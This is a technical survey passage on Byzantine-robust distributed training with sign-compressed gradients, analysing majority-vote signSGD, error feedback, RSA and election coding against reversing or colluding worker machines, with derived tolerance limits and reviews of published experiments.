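| Scale $c$ | Plain average | Sign of the average | Average of signs | Majority vote | Scaled signs, capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | +1 | 0.71 | +1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.14 | +1 | 0.71 | +1 | 0.57 |
| 10 | −0.57 | −1 | 0.71 | +1 | 0.57 |
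| 1000 | −142 | −1 | 0.71 | +1 | 0.57 |

Without a cap, scaled signs would give the same results as the plain average.

A fixed cap is hard to choose because gradients usually shrink during training. If the honest magnitudes fall tenfold, a cap that began at twice their size ends at 20 times, which is enough for one attacker among 20 workers to reverse the average. The server could instead cap every magnitude at the median of the $n$ magnitudes it received. A minority of attackers cannot push that median above the largest honest value.

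### Error feedback

The scaled sign has a sensible overall size, but it gives every coordinate the same magnitude. Error feedback corrects this over several rounds. The worker keeps a memory $e$ of what compression has lost so far, starting from zero, and in each round it computes

$$p = \eta\,\tilde g + e, \qquad \Delta = \mathcal{C}(p), \qquad e \leftarrow p - \Delta ,$$

and sends $\Delta$. Suppose $\eta\,\tilde g$ is $(5, -1)$ in every round. The first message is $(3, -3)$, and the worker stores the remainder, $(2, 2)$. In the second round $p$ is $(7, 1)$, so the worker sends $(4, 4)$ and stores $(3, -3)$. In the third it sends $(6, -6)$ and stores $(2, 2)$ again. From then on the messages alternate between $(4, 4)$ and $(6, -6)$, and their average is exactly $(5, -1)$.

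Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the memory stays bounded if the gradients do, and that the method converges at the same rate as SGD apart from a term that shrinks over time. Their analysis covers a single machine. *PowerSGD* (2019) gives the distributed form, in which each worker keeps its own memory and the system combines the compressed messages.

This memory does not protect against a scaled flip. Honest workers store only their own compression errors, not the attacker's effect on the average. If a faulty worker multiplies its gradients by $-c$ from the start and otherwise runs the normal procedure, its memory and messages are $-c$ times what they would have been.

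When workers have memories, a cap on what they send can make the effect of a larger fault last longer. Suppose each worker may send only $+1$ or $-1$ and stores the rest, and the honest value is 1 in every round. If a one-off fault turns one worker's value into −10, the worker sends −1, stores −9, and keeps sending −1 for four more rounds while the stored error shrinks. After a fault of −1000, it sends the wrong sign for another 499 rounds. An attacker with full control gains nothing from this, since it could send −1 in every round anyway, but the effect of a brief hardware fault could last much longer. The problem disappears if the server applies the cap, because the worker then stores nothing for the part that the server cuts off.

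Another option is to keep the error-feedback memory only at the server. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020) does this, partly because memories at the workers could leak private information. Workers send only signs, so each worker can add at most one sign per coordinate to the server's memory in each round, and the attacker's scaling factor does not enter it. In the paper's experiments, the versions with error feedback did not always perform better than those without it.

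*Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback* (Ghosh, Maity and colleagues, 2019) combines compressed messages with a defence against Byzantine workers. The server ranks workers by gradient length, discards the fraction $\beta$ with the longest gradients, and averages the rest. Because $\beta$ is larger than the fraction of attackers, an attacker's gradient can survive only if the server discards an honest one at least as long. The surviving messages are therefore never longer than the longest honest one, and this limit shrinks as the honest gradients shrink.

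That stops large scales, but it doesn't stop a large number of attackers. Suppose 8 of 20 workers are attackers and the server discards 9. If the attackers send reversed gradients slightly shorter than the honest ones, all nine discarded workers are honest, and the 8 attackers outweigh the 3 honest workers that remain. The paper's guarantee excludes this case. It requires

$$\delta > 4\beta + 4\alpha - 8\alpha^2 + 4\alpha^3 ,$$

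where $\delta$ measures how much of a vector the compressor preserves and equals 1 when there is no compression. Since $\beta$ must exceed $\alpha$, the condition can hold only when fewer than about 14% of the workers are attackers, or 2 out of 20. Compression lowers the limit further. This first guarantee also assumes that attackers run the compressor correctly. A second one drops that assumption but needs a stricter condition.

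### RSA

In RSA, the method of Li and colleagues, the workers send full-precision numbers, and the server takes a separate sign for each message before adding anything up. This order makes scaling ineffective, regardless of which machine carries out the operations. However, RSA gives up the bandwidth savings of one-bit messages.

Each worker $i$ trains its own copy of the model, $x_i$, and the server keeps another copy, $x_0$. The aim is to minimise the honest workers' losses plus a penalty on disagreement with the server:

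$$\min \sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \Big( F_i(x_i) + \lambda \lVert x_i - x_0\rVert_1 \Big) + R(x_0),$$

where $F_i$ is the expected loss on worker $i$'s data and $R$ is an ordinary regularisation term. The penalty is an $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute differences. The slope of an absolute value is $+1$ or $-1$ however large the value is, so the gradient steps become

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta\big(\nabla F_i(x_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(x_i - x_0)\big),$$

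$$x_0 \leftarrow x_0 - \eta\Big(\nabla R(x_0) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}(x_0 - z_i)\Big).$$

In practice, worker $i$ uses a mini-batch estimate of its gradient. An honest worker sends the message $z_i = x_i$, while a Byzantine worker can send any $z_i$. Either way, the message moves each coordinate of the server's model by exactly $\eta\lambda$, unless $z_i$ and the model have the same value in that coordinate.

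Suppose one coordinate of the server's model is 2.0, and 16 honest workers have reached 2.1. Four attackers multiply their copies by −4 and send −8.4. The honest workers pull the server's value up by $16\,\eta\lambda$ and the attackers pull it down by $4\,\eta\lambda$, so it rises by $12\,\eta\lambda$. It would rise by the same amount if the attackers had sent −0.1 or −1,000,000. The penalty also protects the honest workers, because the server's model can pull on each coordinate of theirs with a strength of at most $\lambda$. Where the gradient from a worker's own data is larger than $\lambda$, that gradient determines which way the coordinate moves.

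Choosing the strength $\lambda$ involves a trade-off. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single minimum, Li and colleagues proved that RSA gets close to the best solution for the honest workers. Part of their bound on the remaining squared error grows with $\lambda^2 f^2$, so doubling the number of attackers quadruples that part. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces it, but if $\lambda$ is too small, the honest workers may end up with different models. To guarantee that they agree at the optimum, $\lambda$ must be at least as large as the largest gradient coordinate that any honest worker still has there. These gradients are larger when workers hold very different data, so $\lambda$ must be larger too, which gives attackers more influence.

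Li and colleagues tested the sign flip at a scale of 4 with 20 workers, of which 4 or 8 were attackers. They trained a linear model (softmax regression) to classify MNIST's handwritten digits. SGD failed in both cases. The previous section's formula predicts this, because 4 attackers bring the average to exactly zero and 8 turn it into $-g$.

RSA performed about as well as the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. The coordinate-wise median did slightly worse than the other robust methods, including Krum. The paper presents these results as accuracy curves and does not discuss Krum separately for this attack. The test shows that RSA's bounded pull works where averaging fails, but not that it works better than a median.

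The comparison was also easier for RSA than for its rivals, because the attackers sent it reversed models instead of reversed gradients. When an attacker's copy has the same sign as the server's in some coordinate, the reversed copy lies on the other side of zero. It then always pulls the server's weight towards zero, like an extra penalty on large weights, which helps when the weight ought to shrink. An attacker that knew the honest models could instead send values that always pull against them, which would still have strength $\lambda$ per attacker but would never help training.

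Li and colleagues also changed the settings with the number of attackers, using $\lambda = 0.07$ against 4 attackers and $\lambda = 0.01$ with a lower learning rate against 8. At a fixed $\lambda$, the factor $\lambda^2 f^2$ would have quadrupled, but with these settings it fell to about a twelfth. That adjustment would be impossible if the number of attackers were unknown.

RSA's clearest advantage came in the experiment where each pair of workers held images of a single digit and the attackers copied an honest worker's message. With 8 attackers, Krum and both medians failed, while RSA came close to the best achievable accuracy of about 60%. The paper did not test the sign flip on data divided this way.

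## How many reversing workers can a majority vote withstand?

When workers vote on signs, attackers gain nothing by scaling up their gradients. The outcome depends on how many attackers there are, how much they know, and how often the honest workers vote correctly. Honest workers sometimes vote wrongly because mini-batch noise can flip the sign of a gradient coordinate. Let $p$ be the probability that an honest worker has the right sign in a given coordinate. If $p$ were 1, an honest majority would win every vote, but when $p$ is only slightly above one half, the honest votes nearly cancel out and a few well-informed attackers can decide the result.

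### Blind and omniscient attackers

A blind attacker reverses its own estimate, so it votes correctly whenever that estimate was wrong, with probability $1-p$. The expected number of correct votes among $n$ workers is

$$(n-f)\,p + f\,(1-p) = \frac{n}{2} + n\,(1-2\alpha)\Big(p-\frac12\Big).$$

The expected margin per worker is $(p-\tfrac12)(1-2\alpha)$. It is positive whenever $p$ exceeds one half and the attackers are a minority, so a majority vote among enough workers can withstand any minority of blind attackers.

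An omniscient attacker knows the true gradient and votes against it every time. Only honest workers then cast correct votes, and the expected number is $(n-f)p$. This exceeds half of all votes only if

$$\alpha < 1-\frac{1}{2p}.$$

With Gaussian noise, $p$ is $\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $S$ is the coordinate's signal-to-noise ratio:

| $S$ | $p$ | Limit on omniscient attackers |
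|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.504 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.540 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.599 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.841 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.977 | 49% |

When the ratio $S$ is small, the limit is about $0.8\,S$. Making mini-batches four times as large doubles $S$, which would raise the limit from 7% to about 14% if $S$ started at 0.1. Adding workers does not raise the limit. It makes the vote more certain to come out right if the attacker fraction is below the limit, and wrong if it is above.

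Small groups don't follow the limits exactly, because the limits only describe the expected count. Suppose 3 of 7 workers are attackers. If they are omniscient, the vote is right only when all 4 honest workers are right, which has probability $p^4$. If they are blind, their own mistakes help. The table gives the probability of a correct vote, assuming Gaussian noise and independent mini-batches:

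| $S$ | 7 honest workers | 3 of 7 blind | 3 of 7 omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 51% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 57% | 23% |
| 1 | 99% | 66% | 50% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 92% | 91% |

At a ratio of 0.1, the vote gives the right sign only slightly more than half the time against blind attackers, and omniscient attackers make it give the wrong sign more than nine times out of ten. At a ratio of 2, knowing the true gradient gives attackers almost no advantage, because their own estimates nearly always have the right sign.

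### The convergence theorem for blind attackers

Bernstein and colleagues turned the blind limit into a bound on how quickly the gradient shrinks. Suppose training runs for $K$ rounds and each worker uses mini-batches of $K$ examples. Let $\Gamma$ be the expected sum of the absolute values of the true gradient's coordinates, averaged over all rounds. Then

$$\Gamma \le \frac{2}{\sqrt K}\left(\sqrt{\lVert L\rVert_1\,(F_0-F^*)}+\frac{\lVert\sigma\rVert_1}{(1-2\alpha)\sqrt n}\right).$$

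Here $\sigma$ is a vector giving the noise of a single-example gradient in each coordinate, $L$ is a vector of bounds on the loss's curvature, and $F_0-F^*$ is the gap between the starting loss and a lower bound on the loss. The attacker fraction $\alpha$ appears only in the factor $1/(1-2\alpha)$, which multiplies the noise term. The factor is 1.7 when 20% of the workers are attackers, 5 at 40%, and 7 when 3 of 7 workers are attackers. Cancelling a factor of 7 would take 49 times as many workers at the same attacker fraction.

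The proof first shows that, among blind strategies, reversing every sign does the most damage. An unreversed estimate is right with probability $p$, which is at least one half, and a reversed one with probability $1-p$. It then bounds the probability that the vote fails. For symmetric noise with a single peak, an inequality due to Gauss gives

$$1-p \le \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{9S^2} & \text{if } S>\dfrac{2}{\sqrt3},\\[2mm] \dfrac12-\dfrac{S}{2\sqrt3} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

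This is more conservative than the Gaussian formula. It guarantees only that the vote tolerates about 5% omniscient attackers at a ratio of 0.1 and 37% at a ratio of 1, compared with 7% and 41% in the table.

Next comes Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean. Applied to the number of correct votes, it shows that the vote in coordinate $i$ fails with probability at most

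$$\frac{1}{(1-2\alpha)\sqrt n\,S_i}.$$

This bound is loose. For 3 attackers among 7 workers it equals $2.65/S_i$, so it guarantees a failure probability below 50% only when $S_i$ is above 5.3. When $S_i$ is 1, the bound exceeds 100%, while the calculation for small groups gives a failure probability of 34%.

The bound is still useful because of what happens to it in the last step. In each round, the loss changes by an expected amount of at most

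$$-\eta\lVert g\rVert_1+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\lVert L\rVert_1+2\eta\sum_i |g_i|\,P_i ,$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the vote on coordinate $i$ fails. Since $S_i$ is proportional to $|g_i|$, the product $|g_i|P_i$ has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the gradient. A coordinate with a tiny gradient often loses its vote, but each lost vote does little harm. The total harm depends on the noise, and larger mini-batches reduce it.

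The theorem assumes independent, unbiased estimates with bounded variance, as well as the symmetric single-peaked noise, and it excludes momentum and weight decay. The mini-batch requirement is the furthest from practice, because a run of 10,000 rounds would need mini-batches of 10,000 on every worker. Bernstein and colleagues' separate theorem for mini-batches of one example covers only a single worker without attackers, and they leave combining the two results to future work. They also note that attackers who cooperate, or who are not blind, could control the vote.

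### Is reversal the strongest attack?

*On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (Mengoli, Moll and colleagues, 2025) aims to cover those stronger attackers. The attackers in this paper know the true gradient $g$, see the gradients of all other workers and coordinate their votes. They also know the present and past values of the loss, but not its future values. The paper argues that their strongest attack is for every attacker to send $-\mathrm{sign}(g)$, the opposite of the true sign in every coordinate.

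An attacker makes each individual vote as likely as possible to fail by voting wrong in every coordinate. If the honest workers' votes are held fixed, changing an attacker's vote from right to wrong can turn a correct outcome into a wrong one, but never the reverse. An attacker that knows the true gradient therefore gains nothing by also reading the honest votes.

That does not always maximise the loss, even after one step. Take two parameters with gradient $(1,\ 0.01)$ and curvature matrix

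$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the attackers control the vote and the learning rate is 0.1, full reversal moves both parameters up by 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.102. Moving the first parameter up and the second down raises the loss by 0.118, because the loss curves more steeply in that direction. Full reversal is the best attack when steps are so small that curvature doesn't matter.

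The argument has a larger gap when applied over many steps. Suppose a ridge separates a good minimum from a poor one, and the attackers can win every vote along the ridge. If they always reverse the gradient, they push the model up to the top. The gradient changes sign beyond the top, so reversal then pushes the model back, and it hovers near the top. If the attackers instead keep voting for the same direction, they carry the model over the ridge and into the poor minimum. They can then stop, because the honest workers will keep the model there. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge earlier work on attackers who steer training towards bad minima, and their guarantee covers only the size of the gradient, not the quality of the solution.

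These examples undermine the claim that reversal is the strongest attack, but they do not change the tolerance limit. Attackers cannot reduce the number of correct votes below the number that honest workers cast. If that number is likely to exceed $n/2$ in a given round, the vote is likely to succeed whatever the attackers send.

### Bounding the failure of a vote

The same observation leads directly to a bound. Let $G$ be the number of correct honest votes. If the honest workers' errors are independent and each worker is right with probability $p$, then $G$ has mean $(1-\alpha)np$ and variance $(1-\alpha)np(1-p)$. When the mean is above $n/2$, Cantelli's inequality gives

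$$P\Big(G\le \frac n2\Big)\le \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\big((1-\alpha)np-n/2\big)^2}{(1-\alpha)np(1-p)}} .$$

Since $1+x^2\ge 2x$, the right-hand side is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}\,\frac{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)\,p(1-p)}}{(1-\alpha)p-\frac12}.$$

Mengoli and colleagues prove, under the assumption of symmetric single-peaked noise, that $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\le \frac{2}{S}(p-\tfrac12)$. Substituting this gives

$$P(\text{vote fails})\le \frac{A}{S\sqrt n},\qquad A=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\big(p-\frac12\big)}{(1-\alpha)p-\frac12}.$$

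With no attackers, $A$ is 1, and the bound matches Bernstein and colleagues' bound at $\alpha=0$. The proof in the 2025 paper ends with an extra factor of $\tfrac14$ that does not follow from its lemma. The rate printed in its theorem also has $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)p}$ where the last line of the proof has $\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,(p-\tfrac12)$. These discrepancies do not affect the condition $\alpha<1-1/(2p)$, but they make the printed formula unreliable for convergence speeds.

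In the convergence theorem, $A$ takes the place of $1/(1-2\alpha)$, provided that one value of $A$ holds for all coordinates and rounds. With 20% attackers, the blind factor is 1.7 regardless of $p$. The omniscient factor is 1.5 when honest workers are always right, 1.8 at $p=0.84$ and 3.2 at $p=0.69$. It grows without limit as $p$ falls towards 0.625. (At high $p$ it is slightly smaller than the blind factor only because the blind bound is looser.)

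Akoun and Meyer (2022), in *SIGNSGD*, had already reached the same limit, aiming to avoid the assumption of symmetric noise. They use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the chance of a wrong sign by $1/(2S^2)$, but the inequality alone gives only $1/S^2$, and halving it requires symmetry. Their argument still works with the weaker bound, but the constant in front of the noise term rises from $1/(2\sqrt2)$ to $1/2$. Their theorem also requires $p>\tfrac12$, which skewed noise can violate even when every worker is honest.

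### Near a minimum

The limit $1-1/(2p)$ changes during training because $p$ does. As a gradient coordinate shrinks relative to its noise, the probability that an honest worker sends the correct sign approaches one half, and the limit approaches zero. In Bernstein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, every coordinate's signal-to-noise ratio eventually fell below about 1.15. If the noise were Gaussian, the limit would then be below 43% in every coordinate, and well below that wherever the ratio was much smaller.

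Mengoli and colleagues note the problem and suggest using momentum to improve the estimates. Its effect can be seen on the quadratic $\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$ in 1,000 dimensions, a test function they share with Bernstein and colleagues. The gradient in coordinate $i$ is $x_i$, the noise has standard deviation 1, and there are 27 workers. If 9 of them are omniscient attackers, the expected vote is tied at $p=0.75$, a ratio of 0.67.

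With mini-batches of one example, the tie occurs at $|x_i|=0.67$. Farther from the minimum, the honest workers usually win the vote and move the coordinate closer, but nearer to it the attackers usually win and move the coordinate away. The model therefore hovers about 0.67 from the minimum in every coordinate, which gives a total loss of about 230. Mini-batches of 500 reduce the distance to 0.03 and the loss to about 0.5. Nine blind attackers would not impose such a lower limit on the loss, because the expected vote would still point towards the minimum at any distance.

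For other losses, the same reasoning gives a floor on the gradient. Training stops improving coordinate $i$ when $|g_i|$ falls to about $0.32\,\sigma_i$ with 20% omniscient attackers, or $0.97\,\sigma_i$ with 40%, where $\sigma_i$ is the noise of one worker's mini-batch. The theorem of Mengoli and colleagues has no permanent floor because it assumes mini-batches that grow with the planned length of training. With a fixed mini-batch size, the model may still learn, but the attackers limit how close it can get to a solution.

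### Heterogeneous data

Larger mini-batches help only when the errors come from sampling. If workers hold different data, a worker can compute its own gradient exactly and still have the wrong sign for the group. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) show in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* that, with an odd number of workers, the majority sign is the sign of the coordinate-wise median gradient. The goal of training is to reduce the mean gradient to zero, but a vote stops making progress when the median reaches zero, and on heterogeneous data the mean may still be large at that point.

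They illustrate this with three workers whose losses are $(x-a_i)^2/2$, with $a_i$ equal to 1, 2 and 10. The average loss has its minimum at $x=4.33$, but signSGD, starting near zero, climbs to $x=2$ and stays there. The three gradients at that point are 1, 0 and −8, so the median is zero but the mean is −2.33. Their general bound on the gradient contains a term for the gap between median and mean, and they construct a problem in which this gap prevents convergence.

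Attackers can push the result farther from the mean. If two omniscient attackers join the three workers, they make up 40% of the total. Below $x=4.33$ the true gradient is negative, so the attackers vote positive. The honest workers can outvote them only if all three agree, which happens only below $x=1$. The model settles at $x=1$, where the mean gradient is −3.33, even without sampling noise.

Jin, Liu and colleagues, in *Sign-Based Gradient Descent With Heterogeneous Data*, handle such cases by letting each honest worker have its own probability of being right. What matters is the average over the honest workers, which can take the place of $p$. If $h$ honest workers vote without attackers and their average $p$ is above one half, the vote fails with probability at most

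$$\big[4p(1-p)\big]^{h/2}.$$

For 31 workers with an average of 0.7, this bound is about 7%. Unlike Cantelli's bound, it falls exponentially as workers are added. When the average is below one half, nothing guarantees convergence. In one simulation without attackers, 70% of the workers always had the wrong sign because a minority with much larger gradients determined the mean, so the vote was wrong every time.

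With omniscient attackers, the limit of Jin and colleagues is $f<h(2p-1)$. It looks different from that of Mengoli and colleagues because it counts attackers relative to honest workers. Substituting $h=n-f$ and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\alpha<\frac{2p-1}{2p}=1-\frac1{2p},$$

so the limits are identical. At $p=0.84$, for instance, 31 honest workers can withstand 21 attackers, which is 68% of the honest workers but 40% of all workers. *Stochastic-Sign SGD*, the 2020 version of the work by Jin's group, already contained an equivalent condition.

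The comparison in Mengoli and colleagues' paper criticises Jin and colleagues for describing attackers by the probability $q$ that they vote wrong, when a Byzantine attacker may do anything. That matters little for the worst case, which both papers cover by setting $q=1$. Allowing other values makes it possible to describe attackers with partial knowledge. For large groups, the ratio of attackers to honest workers must stay below $(2p-1)/(2q-1)$, or equivalently

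$$\alpha<\frac{p-\frac12}{p+q-1}.$$

Setting $q=p$ gives the blind limit of one half. If honest workers have a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 and attackers use mini-batches four times as large, then $q=0.84$ and the limit is 36%, between the 28% for omniscient attackers and the 50% for blind ones. Jin and colleagues also simulated the blind case, with 0.9 attackers for every honest worker. Wrong votes became less frequent as they added workers at this ratio.

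Jin and colleagues' guarantee limits the number of attackers and, when the number of workers is finite, also needs a condition on the probability of a wrong vote. It has to hold in every coordinate, so the coordinate where honest workers agree least sets the limit on attackers for the whole model. In practice, a wrong vote in that coordinate may matter very little if its gradient is small.

### Randomised votes

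Jin and colleagues address heterogeneous data by making the probability of each vote depend on the size of the gradient. A worker with gradient $g_m$ in some coordinate votes $+1$ with probability $(b+g_m)/(2b)$ and $-1$ otherwise, where $b$ is at least the size of any honest worker's gradient. In the example with three workers at $x=2$, setting $b=8$ makes the worker with gradient −8 always vote $-1$, while the other two vote $-1$ with probabilities 7/16 and 1/2. The majority is then right 72% of the time, whereas the ordinary majority vote makes no progress.

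The message is still one bit, so an attacker still has one vote, but the honest workers' votes have become more random. Their average probability of being right is

$$p=\frac12+\frac{\big|\sum_m g_m\big|}{2bh},$$

and the omniscient limit becomes $f<|\sum_m g_m|/b$. In the three-worker example this is $7/8$, so the guarantee does not cover even one attacker. A larger $b$ makes the vote noisier and lowers the limit, and with a fixed $b$ the limit also falls as the gradients shrink during training. Chen and colleagues propose adding symmetric noise to the gradients before taking signs, which brings the expected median closer to the mean. It presumably has a similar cost, since the added noise also pushes each worker's vote towards a coin toss, but their analysis doesn't include attackers.

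Experiments on MNIST in *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* show how heterogeneity and attackers combine. There were 31 honest workers, each holding either two or four of the ten digits. They computed gradients on all their local data, so there was no mini-batch noise. The attackers reversed the gradient of the whole training set. In the randomised version, $b$ was the largest honest gradient in each coordinate. Test accuracy was as follows:

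| Attackers added | signSGD, 2 digits | Randomised, 2 digits | signSGD, 4 digits | Randomised, 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 93.1% | 88.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 92.7% | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 56.2% | 91.1% | 82.5% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 84.5% | 81.5% | 92.3% |

Four attackers, only 11% of the 35 workers, lowered signSGD's accuracy by 23 percentage points when each worker held two digits and by 9 points when each held four. When each worker held a single digit, signSGD essentially failed even without attackers. The randomised votes did much better, although the best $b$ would be unknown in practice. Jin and colleagues later tested a version in which workers report typical gradient sizes and the server uses the median, which limits the influence of attackers who report large values.

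### Blind attackers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The largest test of a vote under attack is Bernstein and colleagues' ImageNet experiment. They trained ResNet-50 on 7 machines, up to 3 of which sent the opposite of their gradient signs. They kept the settings they had tuned for training without attackers, but switched off weight decay. The network still learned with 3 attackers, or 43% of the workers. Training was slightly unstable at that level, and a lower learning rate stabilised it.

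This supports the blind limit on a realistic task. It doesn't test the omniscient limit, because none of the attackers used other workers' gradients. The calculation for 7 workers suggests that the two limits differ greatly whenever the signal-to-noise ratio is below 1. The experimenters also had to notice the instability and lower the learning rate in response.

Momentum may have contributed to the result. If the gradient stays roughly constant over the last few dozen rounds and the noise is independent between rounds, a momentum of 0.9 reduces the noise by a factor of 4.4. This raises a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 to 0.44, and the limit on omniscient attackers from 7% to 25%. The method used in the experiment is therefore probably more robust than the one the theorem covers.

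Bernstein and colleagues compared majority voting with Multi-Krum by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 7 workers, mini-batches of 64 and no momentum. One kind of attacker multiplied its gradient by −10, and another multiplied it by 10 and randomised the signs. Multi-Krum's user has to choose in advance how many attackers it should withstand, and the maximum with 7 workers is 2. Multi-Krum failed catastrophically when there were more than 2 attackers, while the accuracy of majority voting declined more gradually.

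Multi-Krum's guarantee doesn't cover 3 attackers, so its failure there doesn't contradict the theory. In this test, voting has the advantage that it needs no estimate of the number of attackers and has no sharp cut-off at 2. The attackers were blind, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better against 2 omniscient attackers.

### Colluding attackers on MNIST

Mengoli and colleagues tested stronger attackers, using 27 workers to train a small convolutional network on MNIST. The attackers each computed a gradient, took a majority vote among themselves, and all sent the opposite of the result. Their vote could be wrong, so they were not truly omniscient, but voting together makes such errors rare. If a single worker is right 76% of the time, a majority vote among 13 workers is right 98% of the time.

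| Mini-batch size | Rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 500 | No convergence above 33% attackers |
| 256 | 200 | No convergence at 48% attackers |
| 512 | 200 | Convergence up to 48% attackers |

These results fit the formula well. If the signal-to-noise ratio were 0.7 at a mini-batch size of 64, it would be 1.4 at 256 and about 2 at 512, and the limits would be 34%, 46% and 49% respectively. Thirteen attackers among 27 workers are 48%, which is above the limit for 256 and below the limit for 512. This is only a plausibility check, because one number cannot describe all the coordinates of a network throughout training. The smallest mini-batches also had the most rounds, so a lack of updates is unlikely to explain their failure.

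Each setting had only one run, so the exact cut-offs could shift with a different random seed. The listed hyperparameters include momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.05, but the theorem uses neither. If the workers voted with their momentum, the ratio of 0.7 would describe the averaged gradients, and the ratio for a single mini-batch would be lower.

Akoun and Meyer used attackers that read the honest votes before casting their own. Let $s$ be the number of positive honest votes minus the number of negative ones. If $|s|$ is greater than $f$, the attackers cannot change the outcome and vote against the honest majority. Otherwise, they try to bring the total to zero, because PyTorch defines the sign of zero as zero, which leaves the parameter unchanged.

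This attack is weaker than full opposition because stopping a parameter does less damage than moving it the wrong way. The printed rule makes it weaker still. When $s$ is positive, $f-s$ attackers vote against the honest majority and the rest alternate between $-1$ and $+1$. Suppose there are 10 attackers and 15 honest workers, who vote 12 to 3, so $s=9$. If all the attackers voted against the majority, the total would be −1 and they would win. Under the printed rule, one attacker votes against the majority and the other nine add up to −1, which leaves a total of 7 for the honest side. If $s$ attackers voted against the majority and the other $f-s$ alternated, the total would be 0 or −1, as intended.

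The attack did not break signSGD on a logistic regression problem. On MNIST, signSGD lost accuracy when more than 30% of the workers were attackers, but it kept learning. Signum, the version with momentum, reached an accuracy similar to that of distributed SGD even when nearly half the workers were attackers. Signum would be expected to do better because momentum reduces noise. However, all the experiments used one random seed, and if the code followed the printed rule, the attackers lost votes they could have won.

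Akoun and Meyer also tested blind attackers that reversed their gradients without scaling them. On MNIST, ordinary distributed SGD withstood them and reached a higher accuracy than either voting method, but it learned much more slowly with 30% or 40% attackers. A plain average keeps 40% of the gradient with 30% attackers and 20% with 40% attackers, so SGD should slow down without changing direction.

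## Can redundancy or weighted votes protect the majority vote?

A minority of attackers can win a vote only when honest workers disagree. If several workers process the same data, the honest ones agree more often, and fewer votes are close enough for attackers to change the result. Alternatively, the server can weight each worker's vote by the worker's past reliability, so a worker that keeps reversing its gradient loses its influence or even becomes useful.

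If two of five workers reverse their own estimates and each mini-batch gives the right sign with probability 0.7, a plain vote is right 58% of the time, compared with 84% if all five workers are honest. If every worker is instead given all five mini-batches and told to send the majority of the five signs, the three honest workers always send the same sign and outvote the attackers. The result is then right 84% of the time again, even if the attackers know the true gradient, but this takes five times as much computation.

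### Election Coding

In *Election Coding for Distributed Learning*, Sohn, Han and colleagues (2019) looked for arrangements that need less duplication. The server divides the training data into $n$ parts and assigns each part to one or more workers. In every round, a worker computes a gradient on a mini-batch from each of its parts and keeps only the signs. Workers that share a part use the same mini-batch. Each worker then takes a majority vote among its own signs and sends the result, which is still one bit per coordinate. The server takes a majority vote among the workers.

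In the deterministic codes, a fixed allocation guarantees that up to $b$ attackers cannot change the result. For five workers and one attacker, the allocation is as follows:

| Worker | Parts of the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | all five |

Suppose three parts give a plus and two give a minus. Workers 3, 4 and 5 compute a plus. Worker 1 computes a minus only if part 1 gives a minus, and worker 2 only if two of its three parts do. These can't both happen, because that would take three minus parts. So at most one worker computes a minus, and a single attacker can add only one more, which means plus wins by at least 3 to 2.

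The guarantee applies to the majority among the parts, which may itself be wrong because of mini-batch noise. Attackers can't add to the error that this noise causes.

This allocation takes 19 gradient computations per round instead of 5, or 3.8 times as many. The general formula for this factor is

$$\frac{n+2b+1}{2}-\left(\left\lfloor\frac{n-(2b+1)}{2(b+1)}\right\rfloor+\frac12\right)\frac{n-(2b+1)}{n}.$$

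It gives factors of 6.8 for 2 attackers among 9 workers and 10.2 for 3 among 15. DRACO, an earlier defence based on redundant computation, needs factors of only 5 and 7 in these cases, but it was designed for full-precision gradients.

Random Bernoulli codes require less computation. Each worker receives each part independently with probability $p_c$, so it processes $np_c$ parts on average. Sohn and colleagues proved that, for any minority of attackers, the chance of a wrong final vote vanishes as the number of workers grows if $p_c$ is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(n)/n}$. This result covers attackers that know the true sign.

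The theory provides little information about small clusters. In the paper's numerical example, the vote among 40 workers, 20% of them attackers, has an error probability below 1%, but this requires a $p_c$ of about 0.61, so each worker would process 24 of the 40 parts. The example also assumes a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 for a single data point and mini-batches of 128, which makes the ratio for a mini-batch 11.3. Honest workers almost never send a wrong sign at that ratio, so a plain vote would also withstand 20% attackers. The experiments used far less redundancy, with workers processing two or three parts on average.

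Sohn and colleagues assume that the workers are trustworthy and that the attacker corrupts only the messages they send. This assumption may be less limiting than it sounds, because a hostile worker could also corrupt only its own message, while the honest workers compute the shared gradients themselves. But the scheme needs the server to distribute the data, so it can't be used where workers must keep their data private.

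### Election Coding under reversal

Sohn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using Signum with momentum of 0.9 and mini-batches of at most 64 images per part. The attackers reversed their signs. With 1 attacker among 5 workers, 2 among 9 or 3 among 15, both kinds of code came close to the accuracy of training without attackers and beat the plain vote by 5 to 10 percentage points. With larger attacker fractions, they beat it by 15 to 30 points. Each curve is an average of three runs.

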